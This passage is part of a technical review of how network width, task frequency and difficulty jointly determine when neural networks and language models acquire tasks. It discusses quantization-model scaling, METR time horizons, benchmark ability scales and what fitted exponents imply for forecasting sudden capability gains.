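The experiment alone doesn't establish exponential growth, however, because it covers only four widths, from 128 to 1,024. Even if the four results lay exactly on the fitted line, a power law with γ of about 1.7 would explain 97% of the variance in ln n, and it would predict a width of only about 2,500 for 55 instructions. Merrill and Sabharwal provide stronger evidence from theory, showing that, under a standard conjecture about computational complexity, the width of a fixed-depth transformer must grow faster than any power of n on this task.

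Other tasks need much less width. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The tasks were to tell whether all the points were connected or to count how often a certain shape occurred. Models with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from 1 layer of width 125 to 10 layers of width 40, had similar accuracy, and the wide, shallow ones ran faster. In one-layer models, the width needed to count loops of four points grew roughly in proportion to the number of points in the graph, which ranged from 50 to 400, so γ was about 1. This estimate is coarse because the widths increased in steps of 100. It is also based on fitting the training data, not on handling new graphs.

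Their theory also shows that, for several graph tasks, a fixed number of layers is enough if the width grows in proportion to the number of points. But it assumes that the part of each layer that processes one token at a time can compute any function. That part can then do much of the work that would otherwise take more layers, and the width does not measure the computation this requires.

Where depth does help, the benefit can depend on width. In a check with one seed per setting, *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* found that increasing depth from two layers to six raised accuracy from 21% to 66% at width 64. At width 192, the same increase raised accuracy from 46% to 51%. If this pattern held across seeds, a width exponent measured with two layers would not apply to networks with six.

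## Many tasks sharing one network

A network can fail to learn a task that it could learn if trained on that task alone, because other tasks take up its units. A language model learns a vast number of tasks at once from ordinary text, so the width it needs for any one of them may depend on the task's difficulty, how often the task comes up, and what else is in the training data.

### Ranking features by utility

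*Why Larger Models Learn More* works out the effect for a linear network that compresses its input to w numbers, where w is the width, and computes every task's answer from them. Each task depends on certain features of the input, and no two tasks share a feature. If the network drops a feature, it makes an error equal to the feature's importance whenever the task comes up. The average cost of dropping a feature is its utility:

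utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature

Unlike networks with superposition, this network can't overlap features to save space, so each feature it keeps takes up one unit. The loss is lowest when a network of width w keeps the w features with the greatest utility. A feature's threshold width is therefore one more than the number of features with greater utility.

This ranking explains why each task's threshold width almost exactly equals its frequency rank, k, in the 32-task experiment. Each task has one feature, and all the features are equally important, so k − 1 features rank above task k's feature and the predicted threshold rises by one unit per task. Task frequencies fall as 1/k², so the most common task makes up 62% of the examples and the rarest 0.06%.

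The experiment used networks of 17 widths from 1 to 64, and a task counted as learned once the network captured more than half of its feature. The small deviations from the staircase come from the choice of widths. For example, tasks 5 and 6 share a measured threshold of 6 because no network had a width of 5. In a version with several features per task, the tasks that did not fit were still near the baseline after a million training steps, ten times the usual number.

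A task's frequency affects its threshold only through its rank, so the exponent relating threshold to frequency depends on the whole mix of tasks. If frequency falls with rank k as 1/k², a task 100 times rarer than another needs 10 times the width, but if it falls as 1/k, the rarer task needs 100 times the width. Adding ten common tasks raises the threshold of every rarer task by ten units.

When tasks have several features, a task's frequency rank alone does not predict its threshold. Suppose 32 tasks occur with frequencies proportional to 1/k, and the importance of each task's j-th feature is 1/j². Some minor features of the common tasks then outrank the main feature of the rarest task, so that task's threshold rises from 32 to about 45. In experiments where rarer tasks were also more complex, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but the utility ranking still predicted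 the losses well.

### What rarity costs in a language model

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, apply similar reasoning to language models that learn facts alongside web text. They treat a fully trained model as a knapsack of capacity M, filled with whatever reduces the loss most. Suppose the loss on web text exceeds its minimum by A/M^α. One more unit of capacity for web text then reduces the loss by α · A/M^(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows. One unit for facts reduces the loss in proportion to f, the frequency of each fact in the training text. When facts make up a small part of the text, they are worth storing roughly if

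f > α · A / M^(α+1)

The threshold frequency for learning a task falls with model size M as M^−(α+1), so the model size needed to learn a task of frequency f grows as (1/f)^(1/(α+1)). Within one mix of data, M · f^(1/(α+1)) compares the model's capacity with the task's demand, where rarer tasks are more difficult.

To test this, Gu and colleagues mixed 10,000 invented biographies into web text, split into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies. For each model size M, they recorded the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This threshold fell as M^−1.152. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, so the predicted exponent was −1.283. A fact ten times rarer needs about 7.4 times the parameters by the measured exponent, and 6 times by the predicted exponent. The thresholds are somewhat coarse because they can only take the frequencies of the 100 groups.

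With 320,000 biographies making up a fixed share of the training text, accuracy stayed near zero in the smaller models and rose sharply to above 60% once the model passed a certain size. This size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the text. At a share of 20%, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The same architecture reached 60% accuracy at higher shares, so it had enough capacity to store the facts. The transition also appeared in the loss, a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

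Discarding facts from the training data can increase the number a model learns. Gu and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters on a mix containing 1.28 million biographies, and it learned almost none. When they kept only 56.25% of the biographies but gave them the same total share of the text, accuracy rose to 39.8%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero. The 56.25% set is only a tenth smaller than the 62.5% set, and each biography in it appeared only about 11% more often, so counting the facts in the training set would not explain most of this effect.

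### Two rare tasks in ordinary text

*Why Larger Models Learn More* also tested tasks with a rule to discover, unlike facts, which only have to be memorised. The researchers trained five models of the open OLMo family, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters and from 64 to 4,096 units wide, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in three-token examples of an artificial task. The first two tokens came from a set of 100, each standing for a hidden number from 0 to 99, and the third gave the answer. In the comparison task, the answer indicated whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, the answer was the sum of the two numbers modulo 100. The models trained on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and were tested on the other half.

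The frequency of these examples ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per token. For the comparison task, three levels are informative:

| Frequency per token | Examples per batch | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | Larger models learn faster, but task loss falls in step with the loss on ordinary text at every size |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | Same |
| 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | Smaller models fall behind one by one, and their task losses level off at different values |

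Model size therefore makes a lasting difference only below a threshold frequency, which lies between one and ten examples per batch. In modular addition, only the larger models grokked, and only at the higher frequencies. The study shows these boundaries as heatmaps and doesn't fit a formula to them, so it has no exponent to compare with the 1.152 for biographies.

Competition may not explain every failure. At one example per batch, a model trains on each of the 5,000 training pairs about ten times in 50,000 steps. At the lowest frequency, it trains on each pair about once, which may be too little for a model of any size to infer the hidden numbers. The smallest model also had 8 layers instead of 16, so its results don't isolate the effect of width.

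### Learning a task and losing it again

The same study explains how a small network can fail at a rare task even though it keeps seeing examples of it. Common tasks change the weights less as the network masters them. A wide network masters them early, so their updates fade and the rare task can use the remaining units. In a narrow network, some features of the common tasks never fit, so these tasks keep changing the weights and overwrite what the network has learned of the rare task. A rare feature survives only if its utility exceeds that of the lowest-utility common feature the network has kept.

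The effect is easiest to calculate for a network with one unit and two tasks. Suppose the common task makes up 90% of the examples, and the unit is aligned almost entirely with that task's feature. At a learning rate of 0.01, one rare example increases the unit's slight alignment with the rare feature by about 2%. An average of nine common examples follow, and together they reduce that alignment by about 17%. A hundred common examples in a row would leave about 13% of it.

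To isolate the effect of forgetting, the researchers changed the spacing of the rare examples without changing their overall frequency. They withheld the rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps, then supplied the missing examples in a single batch. Narrow networks learned some of the task after each batch and forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on. The utility ranking can't explain this, because the best solution doesn't depend on the order of the examples. In the OLMo models, too, long gaps between injections raised the loss on the comparison task at the same overall frequency. Frequency is therefore an incomplete measure of demand unless the spacing is also fixed.

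Gradient measurements in the language models give weaker support for interference. In neurons important for the comparison task, the researchers compared the gradient from ordinary text with the gradient that would most improve the task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly 0 in the model with 1 billion, with a spread of 0.02. Ordinary text disturbed these neurons much more in the small model. But the positive average means that it pushed the small model slightly towards the task, so the only evidence for interference here is the large fluctuation from batch to batch.

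### When extra width does harm

The linear network sees fresh examples at every step, and extra width never raises its lowest achievable loss. With a limited set of examples, a wider network can do worse. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, analyse a student network that learns from the noisy answers of a teacher network. The teacher's hidden units are the features to learn, and the strength of the i-th feature, v_i, falls as i^(−β). With n examples and d inputs, even the best possible student can recover a feature only if

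(n/d) · v_i² / (Δ + ε) > λ

- Δ is the variance of the noise in the teacher's answers.
- ε is the student's remaining error, which acts as additional noise.
- λ is a constant that depends on the activation function, the transformation each unit applies to its weighted sum.

The left-hand side is a signal-to-noise ratio. Other features affect this ratio through ε, because whatever the student has not yet learned makes the remaining features harder to detect. As n grows, the features cross the threshold one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and the student's match with each feature jumps from zero to a substantial value.

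Nguyen and Barbier define the effective width as the number of features above the threshold. For β above 1/2, it grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)) until the student has learned all the features. If β = 1, four times as many examples double the effective width. The amount of data thus determines how many units a student can use effectively.

A rough calculation for β = 1 shows why there is a best width. Each learned feature leaves an error of about d/n, because the student can only estimate it from noisy data. The features that don't fit into a student of width w add about 1/w in total. With all constants set to 1,

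error ≈ w · d/n + 1/w

which is lowest at w = √(n/d). If n/d is 400, the best width is 20 and the error is 0.10. At a width of 5 or 80, it is about 0.21.

In the experiments, test error also fell as students got wider, up to a critical width, and then rose. The teacher had 100 features and 200 inputs, and the students were up to 100 units wide and trained with Adam for 10,000 passes through the same data. With 40,000 examples, a narrower student did better than one as wide as the teacher. Nguyen and Barbier attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra units fit directions that the data can't determine. The joint rule has a positive width exponent, so it could at best describe students below the critical width.

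The theory rests on assumptions from statistical physics that Nguyen and Barbier did not prove, and it covers only certain activation functions, including all odd ones. Simulations matched its predicted errors, but they started from the teacher's own values for the features that are learnable under the theory, so they don't independently confirm how many features are learnable. The students trained with Adam also missed the weakest 5% or so of the features, even with plenty of data.

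### Smooth totals from sharp steps

A network can learn every task suddenly while its total loss falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as an explanation for the smooth scaling laws of language models. It assumes knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently needed pieces first. The k-th piece is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). A network that has learned n pieces still makes errors on the rarer ones, whose total frequency falls approximately as n^(−α). If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, the excess loss also falls as a power of model size, with exponent α.

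For example, take an unlimited number of tasks with frequencies proportional to k^(−1.5), so that α = 0.5, and let each unit of width hold one task:

| Tasks learned (= width) | Remaining loss, relative to no tasks learned | Share of remaining loss removed by the next task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.005% |

Each tenfold increase in width divides the loss by about √10, or 3.2, which gives a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. The individual steps soon become too small to see, even though task 1,000 still goes from unsolved to solved between widths 999 and 1,000. Averages over many benchmark questions can hide jumps in the same way. The exponent of 0.5 reflects how task frequencies are distributed, so it doesn't indicate how sharp any one transition is.

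The quantization model also implies that the frequency of the rarest task a model learns is proportional to model size raised to the power −(α+1). Gu and colleagues later derived and tested the same relation for facts.

Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the idea with 500 parity tasks. Each input combined a task label with 100 random bits, and the network had to tell whether three bits specific to that task contained an odd number of ones. As they increased the width from 10 to 500 units, networks learned individual tasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed an approximate power law. The results varied more with width than with the amount of data, possibly because the starting weights influence which tasks a network learns.

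*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) turns this picture into a mathematical model. A model with N parameters of each kind keeps the N most frequent skills, and progress on a skill depends on its frequency multiplied by the training time. A skill half as frequent therefore takes twice as long to learn, and the learning curves of all skills fall on a single curve when plotted against that product. With one constant fitted to the first skill alone, the model predicted when four more skills would appear in a two-layer network as training time, data or width increased. However, the model's skills are built in, whereas a real network has to discover them, and the fitted constant has to make up for this difference.

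### Tests since 2024

Later work on small networks gives stronger support for the sharp steps. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyses how gradient descent trains a two-layer student network to imitate a teacher. It identifies a sharp transition time for each teacher neuron and shows that many such transitions add up to a smooth power law. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026), a network learned 64 parity tasks, and the transition in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's.

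The predicted exponents have a more mixed record. If the time to learn a piece is inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss scales as the number of training steps raised to the power −α/(α+1), which is −0.29 for α = 0.4. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes a rival "Domino" model in which the two exponents are equal. This seems closer to published scaling laws, but the paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes them either.

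In the Pythia series of language models, Michaud and colleagues found only partial support. The loss on some tokens dropped at a single model size, but the loss on most fell at several sizes, as if those tokens depended on several pieces of knowledge. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) grouped examples whose losses changed together and found abrupt improvements that were not visible in the average loss.

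Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, training language models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and took its midpoint as the token's learning time. Most tokens were learned early, and the number learned at later times fell roughly as a power law. Using the distribution of learning times and one average curve shape for all tokens, they reproduced how fast the total loss fell with training steps, data and model size.

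Some of this agreement is expected, because the curves were fitted to the same losses they reproduce. Replacing each token's own curve shape with a common one made little difference, which is more informative. Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to choose training examples, which made the loss on unseen text fall 11% faster. A single S-shaped curve captures only the main drop in each token's loss, so these fits are compatible with the several smaller improvements that Michaud and colleagues saw.

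A smooth power law is not by itself evidence of sharp steps, so that evidence has to come from individual tasks or tokens. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses measured properties of text, such as how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, to predict how fast the loss falls with more data. Its prediction matches experiments closely and does not rely on a count of separate skills.

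*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the quantization model also leaves out the links between skills. Minniti and colleagues add them by ranking each skill by its frequency divided by how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. Across their 64 separate tasks, networks tended to learn the more frequent ones first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. They then trained networks on pairs of tasks in which the answer to one, the parent, is used to compute the answer to the other, the child. Networks learned the parents first when the children were only 1.1 times as frequent, but learned most of the children first when they were 5 times as frequent, apparently without using the parents. Changing the training mix can therefore change how a network solves a task, and so change the difficulty that a capacity-to-demand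 variable would have to measure.

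## Language models placed on a common scale with their tasks

A large language model learns from a mix of text so varied that nobody can rank its tasks by frequency and read off a threshold width. Researchers also can't afford to train such models on a grid of sizes and seeds. They work backwards from test scores instead. They give each model an ability A and each task a difficulty D, and assume that the success rate p is a logistic function of the difference:

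p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · (A − D)))

where s sets how steeply success rises. This is the joint rule again, with ability in place of the width term. If we write capacity as c = e^A and demand as d = e^D, the odds of success are

p / (1 − p) = (c/d)^s

so c/d is a capacity-to-demand variable. A model's ability equals the difficulty of the tasks it completes half the time.

This definition puts ability in units of difficulty, so capacity and demand share the exponent s by construction, and γ is 1 regardless of how the models perform. Such a scale can help test whether one variable is enough, but it can't show how much larger a model must be to handle a harder task until someone relates ability to size.

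### Rating the demands of a question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates the difficulty of each question from its text, before any model answers it. The paper provides rubrics for 18 demands. Eleven concern mental skills, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five concern fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 and above", with three sample questions per level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five human raters.

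To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group questions by their level on that scale, keeping only those that have no higher demand on any other scale. They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates at each level, and the ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters has an ability of 4.3, based on about 3,800 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would be the same.

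The curves are only partly based on measurements, because half of the weight in each fit goes to an artificial point at level 20, where the researchers set success to zero. The rubrics also group everything from level 5 upwards together, so the abilities above 5 given to some models are extrapolations.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well the ratings predict success on individual questions. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, on the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess. Each forest's score was the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks not used in training and 0.75 for whole benchmarks not used in training. A Llama model fine-tuned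 on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on unseen tasks and much further on unseen benchmarks.

So people can write down in advance much of what makes a question hard for a model. But a random forest can learn any pattern in the ratings without computing ability minus demand. Its success is therefore evidence for the ratings, but provides little evidence about whether the logistic rule holds or whether one number is enough.

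### Human working time as the measure of difficulty

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a single measure of difficulty: the time a skilled person needs for the task. As Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR hired programmers and timed them on tasks that range from a few seconds to about 30 hours. If t is the human time, METR's logistic curve amounts to

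p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where h is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, and β is the steepness of its curve. By Lee's account, the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

A model fails many tasks that are shorter than its horizon. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives a horizon of roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, another model from early 2026. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours for the same model at 80% success. If the 16 hours is the 50% horizon, the odds of success rise from 1 to 4 when tasks are a quarter as long, so β is about 1 and the odds are h/t. The model would then complete 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. This transition is very gradual, since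 tasks must become 81 times longer, from under 2 hours to 144, for the success rate to fall from 90% to 10%.

The horizon estimate also has a wide margin of error when a model can do most of the test. Locating the 50% point requires tasks that the model mostly fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours for this model, a factor of 13. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

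Longer tasks would help, but someone has to find out how long people take to do them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. The times also depend on who does the work, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's sample of people is very small and biased, and that its tasks are unrealistic because they must be scorable by a computer and involve no other agents.

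METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, and any error in them carries over to the horizon. If tasks listed at 200 hours take 100, a horizon based on them is twice as long as it should be.

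The update also tested work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time alone may therefore be a poor measure of difficulty for this kind of work, although neither result includes a comparison with coding tasks of the same length.

In an earlier, more reassuring revision, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. Most of the new values fell within the previous intervals, though these were so wide that a horizon could change considerably and stay within them.

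### Fitting ability and difficulty together

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate benchmark difficulty together with model ability instead of measuring it separately. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores under the logistic rule. Models don't all need to take the same tests. If models X and Y have both taken an easy benchmark, and X and Z have both taken a hard one, X's two scores link all three models and both benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the team works, publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

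Each benchmark has its own slope s. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a gentle slope, because models gain points gradually as their ability rises. Ability minus difficulty therefore predicts which models score above 50%, but predicting the score itself also requires the slope. In the terms used for small networks, the curves line up at their midpoints but differ in shape, and they collapse onto a single curve only after each is stretched by its own fitted amount.

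The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. An exponent expressed in these units therefore depends on that choice.

To make the numbers easier to interpret, they relate ability to METR's horizons:

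time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 · A − 4.58)

GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, which corresponds to a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has an ability of 2.65, or about 3 hours. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the horizon by 40. According to Naam, about five points on the published index correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. By Naam's rule, that interval covers a factor of about 2.6 in task length.

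Two features of the method can distort the results. Most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, where the logistic curve is almost flat, so Ho and colleagues think their fit overstates how hard these benchmarks are. The method also uses average scores instead of individual answers, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves makes it count twice and shifts the estimated abilities, even though no model's answers have changed.

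### Whether the single dimension is assumed or found

Experimenters choose the width of a small network before they test it. The ability of a language model comes out of the test, so there is a risk of circularity: a model succeeds because its ability exceeds the difficulty, and we know its ability because it succeeded. With only one score per model, some value of A would always fit perfectly. The three approaches are exposed to this objection to different degrees:

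| Approach | Difficulty | Ability | Abilities per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General scales | Rated from the question | Fitted to the model's answers | 18 |
| Time horizon | Timed or estimated for people | Fitted to the model's results | 1 |
| Epoch index | Fitted to scores | Fitted to scores | 1 |

Ho and colleagues fit 1,324 scores using 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. They fix two of these values, which leaves 253 free numbers. If models' strengths on different benchmarks were unrelated, no choice of 253 numbers would fit the scores well.

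But the fit could be good simply because newer models are better at almost everything. Even a number that only tracked release date would predict many of the scores. The single dimension needs tests it could fail, preferably among models from the same period.

One such test is to find benchmarks whose scores the fitted numbers do not reproduce. The statistical model explains 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. The errors vary by developer and type of task, which random noise would not explain. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash does worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models do better than predicted and several Claude models do worse. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension,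 "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues found that the ability profiles of language models cross, so a model that beats another on one scale can lose to it on a different one. Knowledge depends mostly on model size, while training a model to write out its reasoning raises its logical, quantitative and social abilities, even in models with only 7 billion parameters. This fits the results on storing facts, in which each weight holds a limited amount of information however the model is trained. The crossing profiles are evidence against any single capacity-to-demand variable as an exact rule for language models, because such a variable would rank models the same way on every scale, apart from noise.

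As a further test, Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to relate horizon to ability, then predicted the horizons of the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This supports a large common component, but ability and horizon both rise over time, so some agreement is almost inevitable. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter test.

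Human time as the only measure of difficulty does less well on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for its coding agents on internal research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success (β = 1.0). In October, it divided them by only 1.6 (β = 0.66). The curve seems to have flattened as the agents improved, so a longer horizon alone would not describe the change. But the mix of tasks may also have changed, and two success rates per month are weak evidence for a slope.

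The type of work also mattered. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code to run trained models, an 11-fold difference in odds. At October's slope, task length could explain this difference only if the coding tasks took people about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* raises the same problem for METR's test, where longer tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge, so the horizon measures several abilities at once.

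Horizons also don't transfer easily from one set of tasks to another. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tasks and tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons calculated from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because specialists do their own work faster than METR's programmers would, but even a tenfold difference in speed would not close it. Tasks that take humans the same time evidently differ in difficulty between the two settings.

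A single ability score thus predicts most benchmark results fairly well. It fails where developers have trained their models for different things, and how it converts into hours depends on the tasks.

### Size across model generations

Within one family of models, ability rises with size. Zhou and colleagues' results show how quickly the relationship breaks down between families:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on all questions |
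|---|---|---|
| Davinci-002 | 175 billion | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 21.6% |
| | 3 billion | 37.8% |
| | 11 billion | 46.3% |
| | 90 billion | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 68.3% |
| Qwen, trained on outputs of DeepSeek's R1 | 1.5 billion | 35.3% |
| | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| | 14 billion | 69.8% |
| | 32 billion | 74.8% |

The Qwen model with 14 billion parameters slightly outperforms a Llama model 29 times its size. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, does worse than a model with 1 billion parameters, partly because it wasn't trained to follow instructions and often repeats the question.

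Even within the Llama models, the odds of a right answer do not grow as a fixed power of size. They grow as N^0.72 between 1 and 3 billion parameters but only as N^0.11 between 90 and 405 billion, where N is the number of parameters. Accuracy flattens partly because the remaining questions are the hardest. Ability should be less sensitive to this, but Zhou and colleagues also found only marginal gains in ability between the two largest models of each family.

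Ho and colleagues separate the effect of scale from that of better methods by using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. They write a model's ability as

A = k · ln F + m

where F is the compute, k is the benefit of more compute under a fixed training recipe, and m is the quality of the recipe. From three generations of Llama models, with four models each, they estimate k at 0.168 on average. Substituting this into the formula for the time horizon gives

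time horizon ∝ F^0.62

Under a fixed recipe, a task twice as long therefore takes about 3 times the compute. The values of k for the three generations range from 0.12 to 0.20, so the factor ranges from 2.6 to 4.8. This factor is the nearest equivalent of an exponent ratio for large models, but it is rough. The 3.69 in the horizon formula comes from comparing models across generations, while k comes from comparing models within each generation.

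The recipe term m rose by about 0.30 a year among leading models, so each year they needed about 6 times less compute for the same ability. In the joint rule, this progress changes the constant in front of the width term. A threshold width measured on one generation is therefore too large for the next, even if the exponents stay the same. Ho and colleagues also warn that new methods could change k, and therefore the exponents. Their estimates of the yearly reduction in compute range from a factor of 1 to 50, mainly because k is uncertain.

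Model size does not fully explain the difference in ability between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which is 1.05. With k = 0.168, closing that gap through compute alone would take about 500 times as much compute. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own figures for how well each model predicts text after pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If so, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining has improved substantially since GPT-5.3. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens and had little unseen text to test on.

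OpenAI's figures suggest a larger role for better methods than Ho and colleagues' central estimate does. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, and better methods account for 0.30 of that, a little over half. With their range of 0.1 to 0.5, the share could be from a fifth to nine tenths.

Progress at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has sped up without a matching change in compute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration,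 with great uncertainty, to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Under either explanation, a forecaster who knew only the size of the new models would have missed the change.

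## What the exponents imply for forecasting sudden gains

A fitted joint rule predicts the width at which networks will start to succeed at a task and, given an assumed growth rate for width, the date. Suppose the leading networks double in width every year, with the same depth and training method, and that a = 4. The log-odds of success on any task then rise by 4 · ln 2, or about 2.8, each year. Going from 10% to 90% success requires a rise of ln 81, or about 4.4, which takes about 1.6 years.

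A task twice as hard has a threshold width 2^γ times as large, so it follows γ years later:

| γ | Delay for a task twice as hard | Delay for a task 8 times as hard | Growth in six years of the difficulty at which half of runs succeed | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 1.5 years | 4,096-fold | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 3 years | 64-fold | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 6 years | 8-fold | 1.6 years |

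A γ above 1 slows the advance to harder tasks, and a γ below 1 speeds it up. The last column is the same in every row because it depends only on a. With a = 12, it would be about six months.

The warning from early success on the hard task depends on a, and the warning from easier versions depends on γ. Success on the hard task rises from 1% to 50% over 1.7 years if a = 4, but over only about 7 months if a = 12. A version a quarter as hard reaches 50% two years before the hard task does if γ = 1, and four years before if γ = 2, however sharp the transition is. Easier versions are therefore most useful when the transition is sharp.

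These percentages are shares of many training runs, whereas a developer usually trains one large model at a time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast for large models has to include both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. If a developer trains one model a year with a = 4, and one of those models has exactly the threshold width, the first success has a 47% chance of coming that year, a 44% chance of coming the year after and a 6% chance of coming the year before. The developer sees a sudden jump even though the probability of success rises smoothly, and even a perfect forecast of that probability can't determine the year of the jump.

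### How errors grow with distance

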